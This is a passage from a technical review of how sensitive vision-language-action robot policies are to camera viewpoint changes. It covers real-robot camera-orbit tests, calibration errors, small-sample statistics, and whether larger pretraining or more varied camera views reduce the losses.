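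Missing information in the images is unlikely to be the main reason LIBERO policies fail after training from one camera pose. Plain π0 did well from new viewpoints after training on 16 others, and the rays became less useful with more training cameras. Both results suggest that the images usually contain enough information, and that policies learn to use it when the training data requires them to.

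*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* supports this with a method that changes only the training and never gives the policy the camera's pose. The method penalises a VLA for predicting different actions from two views of the same moment. It improved success from held-out cameras more than ordinary fine-tuning on varied views did, including at camera poses that the paired views never covered.

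Too little variety in the training views therefore explains the LIBERO failures better than a missing input does. This explanation is compatible with the misalignment Li and colleagues describe, because training from one camera pose does not teach a network to represent other views in a form the rest of the policy can use.

### The need for calibration

Plücker ray maps, OC-VLA, G³VLA and VersaCamVLA all need a calibrated camera. OC-VLA uses the extrinsics to convert the training actions and again to convert the predictions back. In the test with a slightly varied camera, Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the camera before the trials. If the gripper moves without rotating, an error in the camera's measured position cancels out of $T^{-1}A_{\text{cam}}T$, leaving only the error in orientation. If the camera has turned by 10° since its last calibration, a 10 cm step would end 1.7 cm off target.

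Small calibration errors did little harm in simulation. Errors of up to 1 cm and 1°, combined with slight errors in the lens parameters, lowered G³VLA's score by at most 0.4 points. When Han and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm and 5° along each axis, VersaCamVLA's score fell by 2.2 points. But both groups ran these tests with the cameras in their usual poses, where the ordinary images are familiar and the policy may hardly need the calibration. Errors could do more harm when the viewpoint shifts.

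Large calibration errors can be worse than no calibration at all, as G³VLA's results with random values during testing show. Random values are a harsher test than an outdated pose, but a knocked camera causes the same kind of problem here as in 3D reconstruction. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) calls known extrinsics a fragile assumption, and its policy estimates the camera's pose from the image instead.

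## Tests on real robots with moved cameras

Most of the performance losses described so far were measured in simulation, and the physical tests have been small. The 2023 RT-1 trials included 24 attempts with the head camera turned. Several groups have since tested VLAs on real robots with moved cameras, but the most detailed results come from papers that propose a fix.

### Evaluations with no remedy to promote

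*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of change that earlier work had tested. The list includes the tests published with five policies or policy families, among them the RT series, OpenVLA and π0. All five sets of tests covered new objects and new object positions, but none covered a new viewpoint.

The group's own real-robot suite includes viewpoint changes. The suite is one of two case studies that together took over 1,600 trials across 14 kinds of change, an average of about 115 per kind, split among the policies tested. The main finding was that open-source VLAs often struggled with semantic changes to the instruction, such as naming an object by its colour.

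Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 physical trials on three tasks. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the position of the scene camera, which stood behind the scene, to its right or in between. These camera positions are far apart, so moving between them is more like rebuilding the set-up than bumping the camera. The researchers aimed to reduce the number of trials needed for testing, and choosing each trial with a statistical model typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. They also write that policies are usually more sensitive to viewpoint than to lighting or background, but they base this on earlier benchmarks.

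In another independent comparison, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested π0, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies on a two-armed robot. They varied only the objects and their placement, not the camera positions.

*RoboArena* (2025), which compares policies on real robots at several sites, reports a more favourable finding. It lists working from diverse viewpoints as a primary strength of the policies it tested, many of which were trained on the varied camera positions in DROID. This judgement comes from head-to-head comparisons, which show which of two policies did better but don't measure how much moving the camera would reduce either policy's performance.

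When a test recreates a set-up from another lab, the policy may already face an unfamiliar camera pose in the baseline run, before anyone moves the camera on purpose. *AutoEval* (2025) notes that sensitivity to camera angle and lighting makes it hard to reproduce a robot set-up at another institution, even with the same hardware and objects. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about tests that imitate a scene from someone else's dataset.

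### Camera orbits of 5°, 10° and 15°

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* reports the most detailed measurements on real robots. It proposes CamVLA, which predicts actions in the camera's frame, then converts them to the robot's frame using the camera orientation it estimates from the image. The baselines are two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.7, without this addition.

A Franka arm did five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a banana in a basket. The policies received one third-person image and no wrist image. They trained on 100 demonstrations per task from each of five camera positions. For the test, the researchers moved three of these cameras around the robot's base by 5°, 10° and 15°, and ran 20 attempts for each combination of task, camera and angle. Each percentage below is an average over 300 attempts.

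| Policy | Training positions | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

The unmodified policies scored 10 and 13 points lower after a 5° camera move, with a standard error of about 4, even though they had been trained on five camera positions. Each further 5° lowered scores by more than the one before. For π0, the three successive drops were 10, 14 and 23 points.

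Moving a camera around the robot's base changes the image just as turning the robot and table together about the base would, except for the background. An object 50 cm from the base appears to move by about 4 cm for a 5° orbit, 9 cm for 10° and 13 cm for 15°. Policies should do better on tasks that tolerate such errors, and the results partly support this. Neither unmodified policy completed the banana task in any trial at 15°, while GR00T N1.7 had the same 65% success rate at pushing a cabbage towards a target at 10° as from the training positions.

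CamVLA did better at every angle, but it was already 16 percentage points ahead at the training positions. With the camera moved 15° from those positions, the two CamVLA policies lost 50 and 48 points, and the unmodified ones lost 47 and 50. CamVLA kept a larger share of its original successes, but its success rate dropped by about as much. The OC-VLA trials, which also used actions expressed in the camera's coordinate frame, showed the same pattern.

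CamVLA's pose estimates also got much worse as the camera moved. At 15°, they were wrong by 27 cm and 9° on average. A camera 1 m from the base moves 26 cm in a 15° orbit, so at that distance the position estimate would be no better than assuming that the camera hadn't moved. (Only the orientation estimate affects CamVLA's actions.)

### Three new positions without a wrist camera

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* includes a test on a RealMan arm. The baseline is π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on 70 demonstrations per task, each filmed by three cameras at once. The researchers masked the wrist image throughout and tested the policy from three camera positions not used in training. One was farther away, one was between two of the training cameras, and one was higher and looked down more steeply. The paper describes these positions in words and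 photographs but doesn't give them in centimetres or degrees.

| Baseline π0.5 | Training cameras | Farther away | Between two cameras | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop | 30 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Putting a battery in a box | 25 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Taking headphones off a stand | 25 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All tasks | 80 of 90 | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

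Overall, success fell from 88.9% to 53.3%. As in the simulated block-stacking test, training with cameras on both sides of a position did not guarantee success at that position. The loss was concentrated in the headphone task, which needs the most precision. Failures there mostly happened during the gripper's final alignment, when a small error in the angle of approach ruins the grasp and the new views can hide the thin headband.

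Training on the same data with the consistency penalty left success from the training cameras almost unchanged, at 79 of 90, but raised success from the new positions to 67 of 90. The penalty adds no information to the images, so missing information can't explain the part of the drop in success that it recovered. Unlike the CamVLA results, these show a smaller drop between the training cameras and the new positions (13 percentage points instead of 36), not just a better policy overall.

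### Two new views with a wrist camera

In *One View, One Action*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) kept the wrist camera working, as most users would. Their method, OVOA-VLA, trains a policy to predict each action in every camera's coordinate frame as well as the robot's. The baseline was π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks with a fixed third-person camera, again on a Franka arm.

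The camera test replaced the third-person image with the view from one of two other fixed cameras. Each policy attempted to stack two blocks, erase a mark and stack three cups, with five trials per task and view. π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 trials (26.7%) and OVOA-VLA in 18 (60.0%). The paper does not give the size of the camera move in centimetres or degrees.

π0.5 averaged 72.5% over all six tasks from the training camera, but the 26.7% figure covers only three of them, so the two aren't directly comparable. From the training camera, π0.5 must have averaged at least 45% on those three, because it could score at most 100% on the others. The drop was therefore at least 18 points, and about 46 if the three tasks were of typical difficulty.

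When the arm's starting pose was moved 10 cm to one side and turned by 45°, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, almost the same as with the new cameras. The two changes were also tied in the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests, but with so few real-robot trials, a difference between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What five or ten trials can show

A success rate from a handful of trials has a wide margin of error. The simple standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, is about 22 points for five trials at 50% and 16 points for ten. It also gives zero when a policy fails every time, which is clearly too optimistic. The Wilson interval avoids that problem:

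$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, it covers the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Trials | No successes | About half succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–43% | 12–77% (2 of 5) | 57–100% |
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% | 72–100% |
| 30 | 0–11% | 33–67% | 89–100% |
| 90 | 0–4% | 40–60% | 96–100% |
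| 300 | 0–1% | 44–56% | 99–100% |

The baseline's true success rate with the headphones from the higher camera could therefore be as high as 28%, even though it failed every trial. For π0.5, which succeeded in 8 of 30 trials, the interval is 14% to 44%.

Comparing two small samples is even harder. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a fall from 8 successes in 10 to 3 in 10 is not significant at the 5% level, but a fall to 2 in 10 is. With five trials from each camera position, a policy that succeeded four times from the training position would have to fail all five from the new one for the difference to be significant. Liao and colleagues report that typical evaluations use fewer than 15 trials per task, so single-task results can reveal only very large losses.

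Running more trials from the same camera positions removes only part of the uncertainty in the average success rate, because some positions are harder than others. In the RealMan test, the success rates from the three new positions were 67%, 57% and 37%. Treating all 90 trials as independent gives the average a standard error of 5 percentage points. Treating the three positions as a sample of possible camera positions gives a standard error of about 9 points, which more trials at those three positions would do little to reduce.

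### Why the baselines need care

In all three tests, the researchers who measured the baseline also designed the method it was compared with. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it affects what they chose to test. The CamVLA tests stop at 15° because both kinds of policy do poorly beyond that. Liu and colleagues selected three of their six tasks for the camera test. A different range or set of tasks would have changed the unmodified policies' average drop in performance.

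Removing the wrist image also makes the losses larger than many users would see. Both groups removed it so that an unmoved wrist camera couldn't mask the effect of moving the third-person camera, and their results apply to robots with only a third-person camera.

Liao and colleagues warn that evaluators can bias manual evaluation on real hardware. In the OVOA-VLA trials, erasing the mark counted as a success if "most of" it was gone, and a stacked block had to rest mostly on the one below. Such criteria leave room for borderline cases, which are a bigger problem when a result is based on five trials and the person judging knows which policy is running.

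Simulated baselines can be inaccurate too. Liu and colleagues re-ran π0 on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks and report 17.2%, close to what Lyu and colleagues got when the instructions contained file names. Liu and colleagues followed the benchmark's official configuration, so file names in the instructions may have lowered their baseline as well.

### Physical and simulated losses compared

The table lists each physical test beside the closest simulated result from the same paper. The physical losses are broadly similar in size to the simulated ones, but no pair of results is directly comparable.

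| Physical test | Drop in points | Closest simulated test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 15° orbit, no wrist image, five training positions | 47 | π0, 15° in RLBench, one training position | 59 |
| π0.5, new positions, no wrist image, three training positions | 36 | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus, no wrist image, one training position | 74 |
| π0.5, new positions, with wrist image | at least 18 | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus, with wrist image | 26 |

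In the first two rows, the loss on physical robots is smaller, but those policies had also trained on more camera positions. The losses of 16 to 40 points in the OC-VLA trials and the small LIBERO-Plus hardware test are similar. So simulated images alone don't explain the sensitivity to camera shifts. Checking whether simulators predict the size of the loss would require testing the same policy on the same tasks, with the same camera moves, in simulation and on a real robot.

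There is less evidence on cameras that move during a task. CamVLA shows its runs with a hand-held camera only as sequences of pictures, without success rates. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), a person held the camera while the robot worked. The paper's method averaged 43% over simulated and real tasks, 15.6% below its result with stationary cameras. The paper suggests motion blur as one cause on the real robot. Because this policy was trained to be robust, an ordinary one might lose more.

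### Bumps of one to three centimetres

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* also states that performance drops significantly when somebody bumps the camera slightly. The smallest move among the physical tests that report a size is larger than that. It is CamVLA's 5° orbit, which shifts a camera by about 9 cm if it is 1 m from the robot's base. AnyCamVLA claims that a 3 cm shift can halve success, but this is for a wrist camera and probably comes from simulation.

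If a third-person camera is 1 m from the robot's base, moving it 3 cm around the base is an orbit of 1.7°. If losses rose linearly from zero to their values at 5°, π0 and GR00T N1.7 would lose roughly 3 or 4 points from a 3 cm move and 1 point from a 1 cm move. The true losses could be smaller, because the loss per degree was greater for larger shifts, or larger, because a knocked camera may turn away from the base as well as slide.

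To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 63% to 59% on hardware, an experimenter would need about 2,300 independent attempts at each of the two camera positions. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 attempts in their entire study. Repeating the same object layouts from both positions would reduce the number needed, but a test with ten trials per condition would almost certainly miss the loss.

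## Whether larger pretraining reduces the sensitivity

In most of the tests so far, π0.5 handled a moved camera better than older VLAs, and it also had more pretraining than most of them. Larger pretraining may therefore reduce the sensitivity, but the term can mean more parameters in the network, more recorded robot trajectories, more images and text from the web, or demonstrations filmed from more camera positions. Developers usually increase several of these together, so a good score from one big model doesn't show which of them helped.

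### The case that scale helps

When Lyu and colleagues re-ran the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 76.5%, compared with 62.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 3.6% for OpenVLA. *ΔWAM* reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the seven LIBERO-Plus factors to two-armed tasks. There, π0.5 succeeded in 45.6% of attempts with the camera moved, 15 points more than the best of the five other policies. Four of those five did better than π0.5 when nothing had changed, so its lead isn't just due to being better at the tasks.

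A plausible reason is that π0.5 benefits from the variety of viewpoints and robots in its pretraining data, as Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They did not test this, and if they are right, the benefit comes from the variety of the data and not its volume.

Model size is the weakest candidate. π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters, fewer than half of OpenVLA's 7.6 billion.

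π0.5's advantage also shrinks against π0, the closest comparison, which is about the same size and comes from the same developer. In the re-run, π0 lost 24.5 points when the camera moved and π0.5 lost 20.3, a difference of slightly under two standard errors. Most of π0.5's higher camera score therefore comes from its better starting performance and from a difference that could be chance.

The wrist camera accounts for much more. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, π0.5 without a wrist image scored 16.8% on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, not far above the 10.4% for OpenVLA-OFT without one. The two results come from different groups, but π0.5 should have scored far higher if its pretraining had taught it to interpret an unfamiliar third-person view.

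### Camera scores of newer models

Several models from 2026 have LIBERO-Plus camera scores. Cosmos Policy, Fast-WAM and ΔWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. ABot-M0 is a VLA with an extra stream of 3D features from VGGT. w²VLA and OTTER are small policies built on frozen image-and-text encoders. All the policies in the table were trained on ordinary LIBERO data, without the varied camera views of LIBERO-Plus.

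| Model | Large-scale robot pretraining | Unshifted | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Not listed | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 96.9% | 75.4% |
| ABot-M0, retrained | Probably none | 96.8% | 65.7% |
| ΔWAM | No | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| ABot-M0, original | Yes | 98.6% | 60.4% |
| OTTER, newer encoder | Apparently none | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 97.6% | 16.4% |
| w²VLA | No | 88.6% | 9.8% |
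| NORA | Yes | 87.9% | 2.2% |
| OpenVLA | Yes | 76.5% | 0.8% |

Large-scale robot pretraining does not explain the ranking in this table. OpenVLA and NORA were both pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of demonstrations from many labs and robots, yet they are at the bottom. ΔWAM, which had no large-scale robot pretraining, scores 60 points higher than OpenVLA but 14.9 points lower than Cosmos Policy, which fine-tunes a video-generation model to control robots.

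None of these gaps can be attributed to pretraining alone. OpenVLA and NORA lack a wrist image, which accounts for about 45 points of OpenVLA-OFT's score on this benchmark. The models also differ in how long they trained on LIBERO and whether they trained on its suites separately or together. The evaluation code also affects scores, as π0's conflicting results showed, and some scores in the table come from earlier papers. π0.5's score ranges from 72.0% to 76.5% across three published tables.

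The two ABot-M0 scores may allow a comparison with and without pretraining on robot data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the model in *RoboSeed*, and it succeeded in 1,050 of the 1,599 camera tasks. They say they skipped ABot-M0's usual robot pretraining for their runs on RoboTwin, another benchmark. They describe the LIBERO version only as independently trained, but it probably skipped that stage too. If so, the version without robot pretraining scored 5 points higher with a moved camera, a gap of about three standard errors.

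The same retrained version did 7 points worse than the original when the robot's starting pose changed, and the two overall LIBERO-Plus scores are almost equal, at 80.0% and 80.5%. The retrained version also uses a different vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and Ma and colleagues trained it only once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that robot pretraining harms camera tolerance, but it does make a large benefit from ABot-M0's particular pretraining unlikely, unless the newer vision-language model made up for its absence.

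ΔWAM is only a qualified example of success without robot pretraining. It did not train on actions at large scale, but it had a good deal of help from robot data. ΔWAM first adapted its video network with 100 hours of robot video. It also adapted a separate 16-billion-parameter world model to each kind of robot and, before training the policy, used that model to identify which parts of the predicted future depend on the robot's actions.

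The overall result reported for ΔWAM is also doubtful. *ΔWAM* reports a total success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, and defines this rate as total successes divided by total attempts. But weighting ΔWAM's seven published category scores by the number of tasks in each gives 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 comes within 0.1 points of its published total. If the category scores are right, ΔWAM is behind π0.5 overall as well as on camera changes.

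The abstract of the paper claims consistent improvements in robustness, including to camera changes, on both of the benchmarks that test them. On LIBERO-Plus, ΔWAM did improve greatly on Fast-WAM, the policy whose design it follows, from 16.4% to 60.9%. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus it did worse than Fast-WAM:

| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | Large-scale robot pretraining | Unshifted | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
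| π0.5 | Yes | 78.4% | 45.6% |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 92.1% | 28.9% |
| MOTUS | Yes | 87.0% | 21.6% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.2% | 30.4% |
| ΔWAM | No | 92.2% | 19.1% |

All of these except π0.5 are world-action models. With the camera moved, the two with robot pretraining average 25.3% and the two without it average 24.8%. Four models are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but all four lost at least 60 points, so robot pretraining did not prevent large drops for LingBot-VA or MOTUS. Camera changes are the model's clearest weakness on this benchmark, according to the paper's discussion, which states this more plainly than the abstract does.

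### Model size

VLATest found no link between the number of parameters and tolerance of camera changes, but the seven policies it tested also differed in many other ways. On the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, the small OTTER policies had a 49.1% success rate, compared with 0.8% for OpenVLA. OTTER has 67 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen encoder, while OpenVLA has 7.6 billion. However, OTTER accepts images from several cameras, and if one was on the wrist, that would explain much of the difference in success.

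A proper test would train several sizes of one model on the same data and then move the camera. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, did the training half of this. StarVLA-α is a deliberately simple VLA, made by adding a small network that outputs actions to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Ye and colleagues trained versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks at once:

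| Parameters | LIBERO | WidowX tasks | RoboCasa-GR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 97.8% | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| 4 billion | 97.8% | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| 8 billion | 98.2% | 71.5% | 58.2% |

The WidowX tasks simulate a small real robot arm, and in RoboCasa-GR1 a simulated humanoid handles household objects. Increasing the model from 2 to 4 billion parameters helped a lot on the harder benchmarks, and going to 8 billion added about one percentage point. These ordinary success rates show that a larger network can learn more tasks at once, within limits. They don't measure whether its success rate drops less when the camera is moved.

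Ma and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they put six vision-language models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters into ABot-M0. Average success on RoboTwin rose from 80.6% with the smallest model to 85.5% with the two 4-billion-parameter models, then fell to 83.8% with the 9-billion-parameter model. They tested only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 version on LIBERO-Plus.

### Number of robot trajectories

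Ye and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on robot pretraining. They pretrained copies of the same vision-language model on one of three robot datasets or on none, then fine-tuned each copy on the target tasks with all other settings fixed. The success rates are again for ordinary tests, not tests with moved cameras.

| Added pretraining | Trajectories | RoboTwin, 50 demonstrations per task | RoboTwin, 550 per task | RoboCasa-GR1, 1,000 per task |
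|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | 88.2% | 53.8% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 232,600 | 30.2% | 83.6% | 27.8% |
| InternData-A1 | 630,000 | 63.6% | 88.6% | 35.4% |
| Randomized RoboTwin scenes | 25,000 | 79.7% | 88.8% | 33.3% |

The number of pretraining trajectories poorly predicts the benefit. On RoboTwin with few demonstrations, pretraining on 25,000 trajectories from the same simulator raised success by 29 points, while 630,000 from InternData-A1, which includes some of the same robots, raised it by 13. Open X-Embodiment lowered it by 20. All three datasets lowered success on the humanoid tasks.

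Pretraining on Open X-Embodiment halved success on RoboCasa-GR1, even after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations per task. The dataset itself may not be at fault, since other groups have built strong policies on it and the cause may be something in the training recipe. The result does show that robot pretraining can help or harm depending on how well it matches the target, and camera tolerance is not obviously an exception. A policy could see hundreds of thousands of trajectories and still learn little about moved cameras if each robot in the data had its own fixed camera, because the network can recognise the robot or the room and apply the camera pose it memorised for that lab.

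### Web pretraining

Web pretraining makes robot policies better at their tasks. When Ye and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights of their vision-language model with random ones, average success on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 77.5%. The question here is whether pretraining also reduces the drop in success when the camera moves.

The best evidence is a comparison that Tsagkas and colleagues didn't set out to make. They tested OTTER with two frozen encoders that had both learned from web images and their captions, the older CLIP and the newer MetaCLIP2:

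| OTTER's encoder | Unshifted | Camera moved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.2% | 43.2% | 28.0 |
| MetaCLIP2 | 77.2% | 49.1% | 28.1 |

The newer encoder raised both success rates by 6 points, so the drop between them stayed the same. The trainable part of the policy also grew from 45 to 67 million parameters, so the encoder wasn't the only difference, but neither change reduced the drop. This agrees with the 2023 results for R3M and CLIP, which did well in the training environments and much worse outside them.

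w²VLA shows why recognising objects isn't enough. The policy receives a heatmap that marks where the target object is in the image, together with the name of the skill to perform. Normally a frozen MetaCLIP2 encoder produces the heatmap by comparing each patch of the image with the object's name. This didn't work for some LIBERO objects because they don't look like what they are called (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so Tsagkas and colleagues took the object's outline directly from the simulator. In effect, the policy had perfect object recognition.

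When the camera moved, success still fell from 88.6% to 9.8%. The heatmap continued to mark the right object, but in a different part of the image. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the policy had learned which arm movement goes with each part of the image from a single camera pose. During training, they also hid the detailed image features half of the time to make the policy rely on the heatmap. This worked well against other visual changes, keeping losses below 2 points for lighting, background and image noise.

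This is close to the simple policy imagined in the first section, which converts pixels to positions with the old extrinsics. More web pretraining can't fix it, because web images don't come with the position of a robot's base or the movement the robot should make. OTTER uses the same MetaCLIP2 encoder and has a similar number of trainable parameters, yet scored 39 points higher with the camera moved. How a policy uses its visual features evidently matters more here than the features themselves.

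Tsagkas and colleagues propose two untested remedies. The first is to place the heatmap in 3D coordinates relative to the robot's base, which would again require depth and a calibrated camera. The second is to pretrain the action part of w²VLA on Open X-Embodiment while keeping the encoders frozen. OpenVLA's near-zero score suggests that the second remedy alone might not be enough.

### Whether fine-tuning erases what pretraining taught

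The pretrained models may have tolerated camera changes before fine-tuning on LIBERO's single camera removed this tolerance. If so, the low scores of OpenVLA and NORA are stronger evidence about fine-tuning than about pretraining.

The idea is plausible because fine-tuning on one camera encourages a policy to fit that camera's pose, regardless of its pretraining. In small-scale tests on a real arm, Tsagkas and colleagues found that fine-tuning all of π0.5 on their few demonstrations made it overfit severely, so they froze its vision-language model and trained only the part that produces actions. Heo and colleagues had found in their AnyCamVLA experiments that fine-tuning π0.5 on one task from many viewpoints made it worse from new viewpoints on the other nine tasks.

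But a direct test is hard to run. It would have to compare the policy's tolerance to viewpoint shifts before and after fine-tuning, and before fine-tuning the policy often succeeds too rarely from any camera position to provide a baseline. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu et al., 2026) notes that pretrained VLAs struggle with new tasks until they have had some training on them.

The StarVLA-α results suggest that fine-tuning can make pretraining redundant without erasing what it taught. Pretraining on randomized RoboTwin scenes added 29 points when the fine-tuning set had 50 demonstrations per task, 6 points with another 100 per task, and less than 1 point with another 500. The extra demonstrations also came from randomized scenes, so they supplied much of the same variety as pretraining. Camera viewpoint is usually a harder case, because extra demonstrations from the same fixed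 camera don't replace any variety that fine-tuning removes.

An experiment could avoid the measurement problem by pretraining two copies of a policy on equal numbers of trajectories, one set filmed from a few cameras and the other from many. If both copies were then fine-tuned identically on a single camera, any difference between them under a viewpoint shift would be tolerance that survived fine-tuning. Without such a test, erasure remains a reasonable suspicion, but it doesn't support the claim that larger pretraining helps, because a user who fine-tunes in the normal way gets the low score in either case.

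### More camera positions

The models below all build on OpenVLA's pretrained weights and have roughly the same number of parameters, so comparing them shows how much a camera score can change when the pretraining stays the same.

| Model | Main change from the row above | LIBERO-Plus camera tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | – | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist image | Predicts several actions at once, new fine-tuning recipe | 10.4% |
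| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | Wrist image | 55.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | Over 20,000 perturbed trajectories | 92.8% |

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT+ by continuing from the published OpenVLA-OFT weights on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. They generated these trajectories with the same automated system that produces the benchmark. The camera score rose by 37.2 points, far more than any other category. Scores rose by 10.7 points for image noise, 8.9 for object layout and 8.6 for the robot's starting pose. The model still scored only 30.3% on new starting poses.

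Reinforcement learning on the standard tasks with the usual camera did not improve performance on the camera tasks. RIPT-VLA, which had this extra training, scored 55.2% on them, compared with 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

The 20,000 trajectories are about ten times as many as standard LIBERO training uses, so quantity and variety rose together. Other experiments increased variety without additional demonstrations. In Factor World, going from 5 to 100 environments while keeping the total number of demonstrations constant closed most of the gap. In the G³VLA study, re-rendering the usual demonstrations from 16 viewpoints was enough for π0 to reach 80.6% from unseen viewpoints.

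The 92.8% may not hold for larger camera shifts, because the benchmark's camera angles differ from the training views by 5°. Lyu and colleagues later measured 95.7% for the same policy on that benchmark, but 68.2% on the Long suite with camera orbits outside its training range. Part of the drop is due to the suite, since every policy in the re-run did worst on Long. Ordinary OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 34% over the three orbits on Long, so the varied training still helped a great deal beyond the views it covered.

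The camera shifts that Li and colleagues used produced a similar result. The OpenVLA-OFT model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus viewpoints averaged 65.2% on them, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary model. This 15-point advantage was smaller than its 37-point advantage on LIBERO-Plus's own viewpoints. After LIBERO-Plus training, a policy's LIBERO-Plus camera score therefore mainly measures how well it interpolates between viewpoints it was trained on.

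### A few degrees beyond the training range

Peng and colleagues tested what happens at the edge of that range. They fine-tuned π0.5 with reinforcement learning in the ManiSkill3 simulator on the task of placing an object on a plate. (This is not the group behind G³VLA, whose first author is also called Peng.) They rotated the camera by 0° to 20° in 4° steps during training, and continued in the same steps to 28° during testing.

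They compared standard reinforcement learning with a version that also penalises the policy for acting differently when only the camera changes. The simulator draws the same moment from a second camera pose, and the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o,\ell)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \tilde o,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $o$ is the original image, $\tilde o$ the image from the other pose, $\ell$ the instruction and $\pi$ the policy's probabilities for its possible actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they agree. Training treats the second set as a fixed target, so the policy adjusts its response to the original image only.

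A policy could satisfy this penalty by ignoring the image. A second term discourages this by rewarding differences in the policy's actions, up to a limit, when the target object itself has moved.

| π0.5 after reinforcement learning | Average, 0° to 20° | 24° | 28° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.0% | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| With the two added terms | 70.4% | 38.3% | 32.9% |

Four degrees beyond the training range, the standard policy's success rate was 43 percentage points below its average within that range. The first column averages six angles, so the drop between 20° and 24° may be smaller than 43 points if success was already declining towards 20°. Each test covers 128 attempts in each of three training runs, which gives a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the decline is far too large to be chance.

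This result is strong evidence against relying on pretraining. π0.5 was pretrained on the large robot dataset and web data, then trained from six camera angles, and it still failed most attempts at the next angle in the series. The added terms raised success outside the training range by 10 to 12 points, only about a quarter of the drop, without changing success inside it. This shows that a policy can generalize better from the same set of cameras.

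The test used a single simulated task, and the policy reached only 71% at familiar angles. A stronger policy might decline more slowly. But the pattern matches the other results on varied training. The block-stacking policy trained on large orbits did worse at medium orbits that lay between them, and in the CamVLA trials on a physical arm, policies trained from five camera positions lost 10 to 13 points after a 5° move. The training views have to densely cover the region where the camera might end up.

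### What the cameras of DROID show

The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining on DROID makes policies less sensitive to camera viewpoint. The dataset seems well suited to this because it comes from real robots and covers many viewpoints. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,417 third-person viewpoints in it, compared with 16 in the G³VLA training set.

Many of the policies that RoboArena judged to work well from diverse viewpoints had trained on DROID, but RoboArena doesn't report how much their performance drops when the camera moves. The baseline in the OC-VLA trials was pretrained on DROID's 1,417 viewpoints and then fine-tuned, and it still lost 17 points with an unseen camera nearby. The trials didn't include a version without DROID pretraining, so they don't show whether pretraining reduced the loss.

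In its video stage, ΔWAM trained on 100 hours of robot video from DROID and BridgeV2, another real-robot dataset, without the recorded actions. Its camera score was middling on LIBERO-Plus and the lowest of the six policies on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. This may be because video from many cameras can teach a network what scenes look like from different sides, but the policy can learn how each view relates to movements in the robot's base frame only from views paired with actions. *ΔWAM* has no version without the video stage, so this explanation is untested too.

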